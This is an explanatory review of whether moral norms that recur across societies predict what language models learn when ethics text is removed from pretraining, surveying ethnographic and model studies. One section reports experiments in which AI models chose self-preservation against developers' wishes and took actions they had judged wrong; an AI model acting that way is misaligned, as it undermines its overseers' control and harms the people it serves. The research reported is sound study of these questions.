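# Do Moral Norms That Recur Across Human Societies Predict What Language Models Learn Without Ethics Data?

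## What is being asked, and what would count as learning a norm?

A moral norm is a shared rule about how people ought to act, one whose breach people judge wrong and not merely unusual or unwise. People in societies far apart hold that one should return favours and leave other people's possessions alone. Anthropologists have tried to count how often such rules recur, most notably in a survey of ethnographic records from 60 societies, but people have long disagreed about why they recur. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer a new way to study this question because they learn from text that researchers can choose. Researchers can try to leave moral instruction out of that text and see which norms a model learns anyway, an experiment nobody could run on a child.

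The prediction is that a language model trained on text with the ethics data removed will better learn norms that recur in more separate societies. Ethics data means text that states, teaches, argues for or applies moral judgments. The societies have to be separate because two societies that share ancestors, or that took a rule from each other, provide less evidence than two independent ones.

A man borrows a neighbour's drill, finishes his job and never returns it. Suppose a model trained on ordinary text labels this wrong in 90 of 100 differently worded versions of the story, and a model trained without ethics data does so in 72. The norm's retention is the second model's score as a share of the first's, which here is 80% before any correction for lucky guesses. A researcher would calculate retention for many norms, some widespread and some local, and test whether it is higher for norms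 that recur in more societies. One local norm might be that it is wrong for grown men to wear shorts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* gives as a rule that someone could well have grown up regarding as moral.

The prediction is that a model trained without ethics data will retain widespread norms better than less common ones. It could hold even if the model lost most of its moral judgment, as long as widespread norms were affected least, but a model that retained every norm equally well would count against it, however decent its answers. No published experiment appears to have tested this norm by norm, so the evidence has to come from work on related questions.

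### How a language model is trained, and how to take something out

Developers build a language model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for lay readers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Whenever a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the opening of the drill story, it will write a likely next sentence, perhaps one in which the neighbour comes knocking.

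Post-training turns the base model into a model that answers questions. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and they reward outputs people prefer and penalise those people dislike. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its readiness to refuse a request, comes from this stage.

A data ablation tests what a particular kind of text contributes to a model. Researchers remove that text before training, train a model on what is left, and compare it with a model trained on everything. The comparison is informative only if nothing else differs. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduced a collection of openly licensed text, applied the same principle to whole collections by training otherwise identical models on different datasets, with 28 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each model. Removing a topic also leaves less training text, which might by itself make the filtered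 model worse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text bearing on dangerous biology, addressed this by repeating part of the remaining text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the present question. They removed text about AI systems, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. They then tested the resulting base models on scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one, such as securing its own survival against its developers' wishes. On the main set of questions, the model trained on all the data picked the bad action 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. Removing a topic from pretraining can therefore change a model's choices. But the filter removed text about AI and left text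 about human morality in place, so the experiment doesn't show which moral norms a model would still learn if that text were removed.

### Four things that "learning a norm" can mean

A model might have learned that people hold a norm. It could then report that people expect their neighbours to return a borrowed drill and think badly of a man who keeps one. An anthropologist can know this about a group without accepting the norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when an outsider accepts an account of a group's moral code, this "has no implications for how one thinks one should behave."

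Knowledge of this kind is also easy to confuse with knowledge of what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presented six models with a witness to a crime, varying how serious the crime was and how close the witness's relationship to the culprit was. It asked the models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether they themselves would. The median rate of answers in favour of reporting was above 0.9 in every model when the question was about what is right. The rate was much lower when the question was about what people do, and it dropped as the culprit became a friend or a relative. The models' own stated decisions stayed close to their judgments of what is right. Plenty of people who keep borrowed drills would agree that one shouldn't, so a test of whether a model knows the norm has to ask what people condemn, not how they behave.

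Learning a norm can also mean representing it internally. As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a simple classifier called a probe can test whether some distinction can be read from them. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a related method on 14 models. They averaged the activations for scenarios about one moral concern, such as fairness or loyalty, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. These directions separated Reddit posts by moral concern in line with labels from human readers, and base models already had this structure.

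It is harder to show that such a direction is specific to morality. Yu and colleagues included breaches of mere convention as a control, and *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gives a good reason for doing so. That study located the network components that change a model's moral answers and found that their effect on other normative judgments was 0.90 or 1.00 times as large, depending on the wording of the prompt. The models also carried information about which standard was at stake, but when the researchers erased it in eight models, the moral verdict weakened by only a few per cent. A probe that responds to the man who keeps the drill may therefore be detecting disapproval in general. If so, it would respond equally to a man who returns the drill without a word of thanks (rude) or who leaves his own drill out in the rain (unwise). A convincing probe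 would have to distinguish these cases.

The most familiar test is to ask the model a question such as "Was it wrong to keep the drill?" A model that answers yes has given the judgment that matches the norm, and most ethics benchmarks measure something of this sort. A single answer is weak evidence, though. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses changed when two options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and they concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments were unreliable. Tice and colleagues guarded against this by putting each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders.

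A model may be imitating its training data even when it answers consistently. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) and moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). If an ablation removes most verdicts on people who keep borrowed things from the training data, the model has few to copy, so a correct answer from it would be harder to attribute to imitation than the same answer from an ordinary model.

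Finally, a model may or may not act on the norm. For example, a model that manages a workshop's equipment might finish a job sooner by keeping the neighbour's drill. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presents 248 scenarios with this kind of temptation. Each model saw every scenario twice, once as an observer judging which option was right and once as the person who had to choose. One post-trained model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, more often than when the temptation was absent. Of two models built on the same pretrained network, Llama-3.1, the one post-trained by Meta showed a gap between judgment and action, while the one post-trained by the research institute Ai2 showed no gap that the test could detect.

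In these scenarios, "acting" still meant picking a lettered option from a menu. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that carry out tasks on their own, concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act autonomously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a human version of the problem, the "amoralist", an apparently rational person who seems to make moral judgments but isn't motivated by them. Many philosophers hold that a moral belief never motivates anyone without an accompanying desire.

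Conduct is therefore a poor first test of the prediction, because post-training shapes it so heavily. Pretraining has some effect too. When Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining, the models still made better choices after identical post-training. But a researcher who saw a model break a norm could not easily tell whether the missing ethics data or the later training was to blame. Merely knowing that people hold a norm is too low a bar, because a model could learn this from almost any collection of novels. The best test of the prediction uses the judgments a base model gives across many wordings, with probes to check whether anything systematic underlies them.

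### Three things that "without ethics data" can mean

In its weakest sense, "without ethics data" means that nobody gave the model moral post-training. The model's pretraining data still includes millions of sermons, advice columns and court judgments. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched one open model's training data for documents that shared phrases with its English answers to moral questions. Of the matching documents, 96.4% came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. Some imbalance was bound to appear because there is far more pretraining text, and a matching phrase does not prove that a document shaped the answer. Still, skipping moral post-training clearly leaves most of the moral text in the training data.

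Most of the existing evidence concerns only this weak sense. Yu and colleagues examined base models that had gone through ordinary pretraining. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) investigates whether a base model can label moral cases without human answers to learn from, but the technique appears to work only for concepts that pretraining has already made salient. The LessWrong forum post *evidence of value convergence without rlhf* reports that in 82% of 50 trials, base models advised against a fictional plan to use a sentient alien species as unpaid labour, but their pretraining data presumably included a good deal about slavery.

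The prediction needs a stricter sense of "without ethics data", in which pretraining itself includes no explicit moral text. The filter would remove the maxim that one should return what one borrows, and the fable that teaches it, but keep a plain account of a man who never returned a drill and a neighbour who stopped lending him things. The line is hard to draw because ordinary narrative is full of small moral judgments, such as "shamelessly" in "He shamelessly kept it." The remaining text would be indirect evidence. A reader could infer a rule from it, but it would not state the rule. People can learn a good deal from such evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), children can acquire much of what they need to know about local norms without anyone setting out to teach them. However, children also learn from being scolded,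 which does not happen to models in pretraining.

The strictest sense allows no human text at all. One could put artificial agents in a simulated world where they can lend each other tools, let them learn by trial and error, and see whether returning the tools becomes the rule. The agents would have no language and no human society to know about, so half of the tests above would not apply, and only conduct and internal activity would be left to examine. Some theories of human norms could still be applied, because they don't require norms to be stored as sentences in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal that people store norms implicitly, as maps of which behaviour brings rewards in which surroundings. This experiment would test whether cooperation alone produces the norm, but it would not show what a language model can recover from filtered text.

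### Rival explanations of a positive result

Suppose researchers removed explicit moral text from pretraining and found that retention rose with recurrence. Leakage could produce that pattern, because every filter misses some ethics data, and if people write most about the most widespread norms, more text about those norms would get through. The model might instead infer the norms from descriptions of social life, in which owners ask for their drills back and people stop lending to borrowers who keep them. Or it might reason its way to a moral truth, as it might work out a theorem it had never seen. Only this last explanation would directly support moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them.

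Another LessWrong post, *value alignment without moral training preliminary evidence*, argues for something close to the reasoning explanation. The experimenter gave five models a fictional scenario with no legal risk, no reputation at stake and nobody watching, and the models rejected the proposed practice in 97 of 100 trials. The models had learned from ordinary human text, including moral arguments, so the experiment cannot show whether they reasoned their way to that conclusion or had read it.

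## Which moral norms recur across societies?

To test the prediction, a researcher needs to know the share of sampled societies in which ethnographers have recorded each norm. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) produced most of the available figures in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, while testing their theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral norms are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, to derive seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting possession. They predicted that people would regard all seven as morally good wherever they occur.

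### Seven norms in 60 societies

The researchers took their material from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' accounts of peoples they have lived among). They used the archive's standard sample of 60 societies, which covers six regions and was designed partly to reduce Galton's problem, that societies with shared ancestors or neighbours are not separate data points. A society qualified only if the archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and a trained ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year with a working knowledge of the language. The researchers collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms, added others through keyword searches and removed duplicates. That left 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

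Two of the authors then read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Words such as "duty" or "virtuous" counted as approval, as did reports that people condemned the opposite behaviour, and even a bare mention of "property rights". A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, went through the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had judged relevant, and the three resolved all their disagreements through discussion. People regarded the behaviour as good in 961 of the final 962 observations.

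The exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, whose ethnographer wrote that they admire open theft because it shows the thief isn't intimidated by anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

The norms differed much more in how widespread they were. Respect for property appeared in 90% of the 60 societies, helping kin in 78%, helping one's group in 73%, reciprocity in 72%, respect for superiors in 58%, bravery in 53% and the fair division of disputed resources in 15%. No region differed significantly from the others.

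The figure of 961 out of 962 shows that where an ethnographer mentioned one of these behaviours in moral terms, people nearly always approved of it. Only the percentages measure recurrence across societies. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, Curry said, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The evidence supports little more than the paper's description of the seven behaviours as "plausible candidates for universal moral rules".

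### Why the percentages are rough

A society may hold a norm that is missing from its ethnographic record. An ethnographer who came to study canoe-building, for example, may never have mentioned gratitude. Curry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between the number of norms they recorded for a society and the number of paragraphs the archive held on it (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). They recorded all seven norms for the Hokkien of Taiwan, but only one for the Khasi of India and one for the Somali. It is unlikely that the Somali hold so many fewer of these norms than the Hokkien do.

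The percentages therefore probably understate how many societies hold each norm, as the authors argue. Other errors could bias the percentages in either direction. The coders depended on the ethnographers' wording, and a phrase like "property rights" may reflect the anthropologist's concepts more than those of the people described. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023), a study of belief in punishing gods across 15 cultures, lists wider problems with coded ethnographic databases, including systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

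The fairness figure is the least reliable of the seven. Before the coders discussed their disagreements, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for property, between 0.47 and 0.66 for most of the other norms, and only 0.14 for fairness. The third coder had counted general praise of sharing, while the researchers wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. That coder marked 148 paragraphs that the researchers had not, and they agreed on only 22. The final count used the narrower definition and included 17 paragraphs. The ethnographies contained plenty of praise for generosity and scorn for stinginess, so a broader definition would probably have given fairness a much higher share.

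Definitions also affect how often the other norms are found. There are many ways to help kin, while bravery is only one of several displays of strength or status that the theory expects people to admire. The statistics support only a coarse ranking. Property appeared in significantly more societies than bravery, respect or fairness, and fairness appeared in fewer than any other norm. The remaining differences could be due to chance, so a researcher testing language models could not treat helping kin (78%) as more widespread than reciprocity (72%). They would also have to add some truly local norms to get a useful range of prevalence.

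The survey also recorded whether a norm was present, not how strongly people held it. A society where an unpaid debt ruins the debtor counts the same as one where it only annoys the creditor. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the norms differently, with some putting family ahead of the group and others putting the group first.

The 72% figure for reciprocity includes revenge, because the codebook puts seeking revenge for an injury in the same category as returning a favour. It is therefore not the share of societies that approve of returning favours. The codebook counts avenging a dead relative as helping kin. The paper cites older counts that treat revenge separately. In one, 48 of 80 societies prescribed taking revenge. In another, of 168 societies, people considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate in 90 and a moral imperative in 38. By these counts, revenge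 is roughly as widespread as bravery. If the prediction is right, a model trained without ethics data should retain some approval of revenge.

Older counts give some independent support for other norms. They show private property in 70 of 84 societies. A study of ten foraging societies found that all ten favoured helping kin, but only five treated cheating as morally deviant. In most cultures, adults widely train children to be obedient, but they may demand obedience from children that they would not demand from one another.

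### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) tried to automate the slow work of reading thousands of paragraphs by hand. They listed words and phrases for upholding and for violating each of the seven norms, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "deadbeat dad" for failing one's family. They expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related words, and deleted the mistakes by hand. A program then calculated what percentage of the words in each paragraph belonged to each list. They ran it on 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60.

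Most of the norms again appeared in most of the societies by this method, from 47% for fairness to 90% for group loyalty. The researchers checked the program against the earlier hand coding on 2,436 paragraphs and reported that it correctly predicted whether a norm was present about 80% of the time. For family values, a program that always answered "absent" would have been right 94% of the time, because human coders had found them in only 138 of the paragraphs. The program identified 110 of those 138 and wrongly flagged another 469. Its kappa with the hand coding, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

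These errors inflate most of the shares. In the original 60 societies, the program detected fairness in 58%, while human coders had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program makes similar errors everywhere, so the true shares in the 196 new societies are probably close to those in the first 60. The moral words turned up at nearly the same rate in both groups, which gives this argument some support. This suggests that the original findings weren't peculiar to the first sample, but the new percentages are too inaccurate to replace the old ones. The program also can't distinguish praise from blame, so a paragraph calling it good to help one's family would score the same as one calling it bad.

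The passages that the researchers read themselves are more informative, because some look like counterexamples. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt. Another reported that they have no concept of a moral obligation to reciprocate, and recalled a Navajo man thanking him by saying "you can do it again some day". Because specialists can disagree this much about the same people, a count that relies on one ethnographer per society could change if it used a different ethnographer.

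Other passages describe admired thieves. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and on the island of Wogeo, off New Guinea, relatives laughed when boys raided another village's gardens. Among the Sarakatsani, shepherds in Greece, even the victims admired an animal thief who got away with it. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between norms, here courage and respect for property. That is plausible, but in the Bedouin and Wogeo cases the owners were also outsiders. The first survey's codebook had allowed for this by defining the norm as not stealing "from your group at least". The !Kung of southern Africa are harder to explain as a conflict between norms. According to their ethnographer, they attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave masculinity and admire only healers. They seem to lack one form of the bravery norm.

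### Harm

None of the seven norms is a rule against hurting people as such. Paul Bloom, a psychologist at Yale, raised this in a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper. He suspected that an unprovoked punch in the face would get a person into trouble in any community, and he noted that even the youngest babies researchers can test react against such acts. He also pointed out that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of the dead. He argued that to show morality is cooperation, one has to show both that people moralise cooperation and that they don't moralise other things.

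According to the reply, harm has no fixed moral value. People condemn it when it is uncooperative, as in battery, and approve of it when it serves cooperation, as in punishment or self-defence. In competition over mates or between groups, they may not moralise it at all. The reply attributes rules about corpses to protection against infection, and rules about sex to cooperation, since infidelity, for example, breaks an exchange between partners. Whether the theory can explain everything people moralise remains to be seen, as the reply acknowledges.

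Researchers can check the claim in the reply about harm. The reply about sex is less convincing, because it is hard to think of a sexual rule that none of the seven kinds of cooperation could cover. The authors showed the same flexibility when two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, offered the Indian norm against killing cows as one unrelated to cooperation. They suggested that people might think of cows as family, and cited a Hindi saying that the cow is our mother.

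The survey didn't count how many societies condemn unprovoked violence, so it has no recurrence figure for harm to compare with the 90% for property. It has none for honesty either. Curry and colleagues came across honesty in the ethnographies, along with hospitality, chastity and hard work, but they coded only their seven behaviours.

The best direct evidence on how people judge hitting comes from *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016), a study of 322 people in ten societies. Eight of the societies were small and traditional, including the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine. Participants heard short stories in which someone struck another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. They rated how bad the act was, whether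 the person who did it deserved punishment and how it would affect that person's reputation.

People in all ten societies judged deliberate battery negatively. Nearly everywhere, they judged it much less harshly, often as neutral, when the person hit someone in self-defense or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. This supports the view that people's judgment of harm depends on its purpose. In one story, a man hit a weak person believing that toughening him up was praiseworthy, and no society treated this sincere moral belief as an excuse.

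The study mainly examined intention, whose effect on judgments differed between societies. Overall, when an act was deliberate or the person had a motive for it, the odds of a rating one point harsher on the five-point scale were about five times as high. This factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning a well and only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, in Fiji. The samples were small, with about 32 people per society, so each comparison within a society on a single story was between two groups of roughly 16. Still, societies can evidently share a rule against poisoning wells and disagree about whether an accident excuses it.

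People can judge an accident harshly and still understand that it was unintentional. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They believe that it brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, that the punishment can fall on innocent people, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they understand the difference between knowing and not knowing. Astuti and Bloch argue that they are considering both who is to blame and what such an act would mean for society. A single rating of "badness" could easily mix the two.

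Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people condemned wrongs less severely when they happened far away or when an authority had approved them. The survey's codebook also counted going to war for one's group as a form of loyalty. Together with the figures on revenge, this evidence suggests that the widespread norm is closer to "do not attack a member of your own community without a good reason" than to "do not harm". A test item for a language model would therefore have to specify the victim and the reason for the harm, or it might test a norm that few societies hold.

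### Fairness in the ultimatum game

The 15% figure for fairness depends so much on a definition that a different kind of evidence is useful. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money, and the proposer offers a share of it to an anonymous second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who cared only about money and expected the same of others would offer as little as possible.

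University students playing the ultimatum game most often offer half the money. Their average offer is between 40% and 45%, and responders refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) asked whether this behavior was human nature or a habit of students in market economies. Twelve field researchers ran the game, for substantial sums, in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders, slash-and-burn gardeners and small farmers.

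People did not behave as the selfish model predicts in any of the 15 societies. But the societies differed far more than groups of students do, with average offers ranging from about a quarter of the money to nearly three-fifths. Offers and contributions tended to be more generous in societies where people bought and sold more in markets and in those where everyday life rewarded cooperation more. These two features accounted for much of the difference between societies, while age, sex, wealth and other individual traits explained little. People often played much as they dealt with one another in daily life.

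These results suggest that some concern for sharing is widespread but that an even split is not a universal rule. They are only indirect evidence of a moral norm, because an offer is an action rather than a judgment. A proposer may offer 40% for fear that the responder will reject a lower offer. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, students most often offer nothing, and their average offer falls to between 20% and 30%. Refusals are closer to moral judgments, since the responder gives up money to reject an offer, but they may also express anger or pride.

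People can also agree that a division should be fair but disagree about what fairness requires. In their comment on Curry and colleagues' survey, Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a shared sum. That player thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

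### Moral Foundations Theory and recent surveys

The main alternative list of basic moral concerns comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which psychologists developed to describe how moral judgment varies between cultures and political groups. Its original version has five foundations: care, which covers harm; fairness; loyalty; authority; and purity, which concerns contamination of the body or spirit. Curry and colleagues object that the theory has no foundation for family, reciprocity, bravery or property. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, criticizes morality-as-cooperation for neglecting disgust, and with it purity.

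Psychologists test the theory with questionnaires. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023) introduced a new one, based on data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most participants in psychology experiments.) The answers indicated that fairness is two concerns, equality and proportionality, the same principles the players in the work experiment disagreed about. *Separate and unequal* (2026) accordingly lists six domains in the current form of the theory. The 2023 study also found that the relationships among the six domains, and between them and other traits, varied across cultures.

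*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports a different result. Across 30 societies, a short version of the older questionnaire produced the original five factors in both WEIRD and other cultures. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a questionnaire that doesn't ask about equality and proportionality separately can't reveal a split between them.

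Neither result measures recurrence. A factor analysis shows which answers tend to go together, so it could find the same five factors in two countries even if people in one of them cared much less about purity. The samples also differ greatly from the ethnographic ones. Mohammad Atari, who led the 2023 study, acknowledged the limits of relying on educated people with internet access, as Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reported in *Decoding morality across cultures*.

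Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly continued in this direction, comparing modern countries on questions other than which norms people hold. *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures* (Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana, 2025) used two international datasets to examine whether a culture's values affect how much physical involvement in a harm influences people's moral judgment of it. *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026) covered 67 countries and found that people in more collectivist countries place more private importance on being moral. Such studies can show that moral psychology varies, but they don't provide new figures on how often norms recur, so the survey of 60 societies still appears to be the best source for those.

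### The case against moral universals

The philosopher Jesse Prinz concluded in 2007 that "it is difficult to find examples of moral universals" and that if any substantive ones exist, nobody has yet identified them. Curry and colleagues quote him to represent the view they say their survey refutes. The survey does count against an extreme version of that view, such as John Locke's 1690 claim that whole societies somewhere condemn almost any moral principle one could name. The survey's 3,460 paragraphs contained only one such case, a society that admired open theft, and they should have contained more if Locke were right.

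Prinz could more convincingly reply that the agreement depends on describing the norms in very general terms. Nearly every society in the sample respected property, but Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own what. In some societies people could own one another, so a norm of respecting property could forbid helping a slave to escape. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that the shares would have been lower if they had coded narrower rules. How widely a norm recurs thus depends partly on how broadly it is worded, and a fair test of the prediction would have to compare norms of similar breadth. Otherwise a model might seem to retain widespread norms better only because vague rules are easier to get right.

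In 2010, the philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon accepted that every culture may have norms, but argued that researchers had not shown that many cultures have specifically moral ones, in any rich sense of the word. The survey only partly addresses this objection. Its coders accepted "taboo", "shameful" and "prohibited" as signs of moral disapproval, and its codebook classed following local conventions as group loyalty and using the proper forms of address as respect. The survey could therefore count behaviour that people found rude as well as behaviour they found wrong. This matters most for deference, where manners and morals overlap, and least for theft.

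Societies with identical norms would still need a way to settle conflicts between those norms. The philosopher David Wong, another of the survey's commentators, gives the example of a father who steals a sheep. Confucius held that the son should not report him. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued family and condemned theft, so a survey that recorded only which norms were present would have found no difference between them.

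Researchers may also find only the norms they look for. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts from inventories of acts that ancient peoples believed would bring divine punishment, and questions whether current theories cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. The survey took its seven norms from a theory, so it would have missed any widespread norm that the theory didn't predict. This doesn't weaken the evidence for the norms it did find, but a list of the most widespread norms could be missing some.

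The grades below reflect only the strength of the evidence that a norm recurs, before any correction for common ancestry or borrowing. To get a strong grade, a norm must appear in a high share of the 60 societies and have support from at least one other count.

| Norm | Share of the 60 societies | Other evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 90% | Private property in 70 of 84 societies in an older count | Some societies admire theft, especially from outsiders | Strong within the group |
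| Kin | 78% | Favoured in 10 of 10 foraging societies | Broad category that includes avenging relatives | Strong |
| Reciprocity | 72% | Cheating counted as deviant in 5 of 10 foraging societies | Combines returning favours with revenge | Moderate |
| Deference | 58% | Most cultures train children to be obedient | Hard to separate from etiquette | Moderate |
| Harm | Not counted | All ten societies in Barrett and colleagues' study condemned deliberate battery | Few societies, small samples, and exceptions for revenge and war | Moderate for unprovoked attacks within the group |
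| Fairness | 15% | No society in Henrich and colleagues' games was purely selfish | Coders disagreed about the definition, and offers varied widely | Weak for any specific rule of division |

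## Did these norms arise independently?

Respect for property appears in 54 of the 60 societies that Curry and colleagues surveyed. If these societies each arrived at the rule independently, something about human life must keep producing it. But if they all inherited it from one ancestral people, the rule arose only once, and its recurrence shows only that people tend to keep it. This is known as Galton's problem because Francis Galton raised it in the 1880s, when Edward Tylor presented an early statistical comparison of societies.

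### How societies come to share a norm

Societies can share a norm because they inherited it from common ancestors. Seven of the 60, including the Iban of Borneo, the Tikopia and the Trobriand Islanders, speak languages in the Austronesian family, which spread from Taiwan as far as Madagascar and Easter Island. If the first speakers had a rule about repaying gifts, all seven societies could have inherited it.

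Societies also borrow from each other through trade, marriage and conquest. For example, the Ngaju of Borneo have a sky god, Hatara, whose name may come from that of the Hindu god Batara Guru, according to *Pulotu*, a database of Austronesian religion (Watts, Sheehan and colleagues, 2015). A borrowed norm can be harder to spot because it doesn't always come with a foreign name.

Missionaries and colonial governments may also have changed a society before any ethnographer arrived. An older database, the Ethnographic Atlas, records the Chamorro of the western Pacific as believing in a moralising high god (a powerful creator who watches for wrongdoing and punishes it) and Samoans as having no such belief. According to Watts and colleagues, neither people traditionally held this belief, and both had converted to Christianity before the date the entries describe. Treating the Chamorro as a separate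 case would therefore count Christianity again.

The survey of 60 societies is open to the same error. Half of its sources appeared in 1967 or later, and all eleven societies in its circum-Mediterranean region are mainly Muslim or Christian. The even spread of the norms across world regions is only partly reassuring. The Akan of West Africa and the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, each have six of the seven norms. These two societies can't have borrowed the norms from each other, but missionaries reached both of them.

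### How much evidence 60 societies provide

Curry and colleagues used a stratified random sample: the archive's staff divided well-described societies into groups and drew from the groups at random. This limits the number of closely related or neighbouring societies in the sample. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that it does not "completely solve" the problem, and they recommend newer statistical techniques that correct for shared history during the analysis. Ringen, Duda and Jaeggi (2019) write more bluntly in *The evolution of daily food sharing* that "there are no truly independent societies".

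One remedy is to calculate an effective sample size, the number of unrelated societies that would provide as much information as the related ones. Suppose that the 60 societies fall into 12 equal clusters of five, and that the correlation between societies in the same cluster is 0.5. (At 0, knowing about one society would tell you nothing about the others in its cluster, and at 1 they would always match.) The effective sample size is the number of societies divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of a cluster and r is the correlation:

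60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 60 / 3 = 20

The 60 societies would then count as 20 independent cases, or as 12 if the correlation were 1. These inputs are illustrative, and the real correlation would differ from norm to norm.

A smaller effective sample does not change the percentages but makes them less certain. For reciprocity, which the survey found in 72% of societies, the 95% margin of error would grow from about ±11 percentage points to about ±20. The survey's ranking of norms, already coarse, would become less precise.

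The calculation also depends on what counts as a unit. According to the encyclopedia entry *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, Flower, another critic of Tylor's paper, insisted that the units compared be of equivalent value. If small communities take a norm from a larger religious or political unit, the entry states, the researcher should reduce the effective sample towards the number of larger units. Seven mostly Muslim societies that forbid theft on religious grounds would then count as closer to one case than to seven.

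### Counting origins on a family tree

Researchers who know how societies are related can try to count directly how many times a norm arose. They use phylogenetic methods, which anthropologists adapted from evolutionary biology and which usually start with a family tree of languages. Languages that share many cognates (words descended from the same ancestral word) probably separated recently, and a program searches for the trees that best fit the vocabulary. The researcher then marks which societies have the norm and fits a model in which a society on any branch can gain or lose it. The fitted model gives the probability that each ancestral society had the norm, and the researcher can use these probabilities to estimate how often it arose.

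In a hypothetical family tree, eight societies sit on two branches of four, and four of the societies require borrowers to return tools. If those four make up one whole branch, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had the rule. If two are on each branch, the rule may have arisen more than once, or it may have arisen early and some societies may have lost it. The estimate of how often it arose then depends heavily on whether societies lose such rules more easily than they gain them.

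Watts and colleagues applied the method to headhunting in 88 Austronesian cultures. They concluded that the ancestral Austronesian people probably practised it and that cultures lost it more readily than they gained it. Although the people of Nias, in Indonesia, live far from other headhunters, they may have inherited the practice rather than invented it separately, because they are closely related to headhunting peoples. The case of Simbo and Roviana, in the Solomon Islands, is less clear. In the model, both peoples inherited headhunting from a common ancestor, but they traded regularly, so one may have copied it from the other.

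Some of the same researchers studied 96 Austronesian cultures in *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods* (2015). They found that belief in some form of supernatural punishment helped drive political complexity, while belief in moralising high gods came after it. They suggest that the idea of such a god spread through exchange between complex societies. If so, far more societies believed in a moralising high god than came up with the idea independently.

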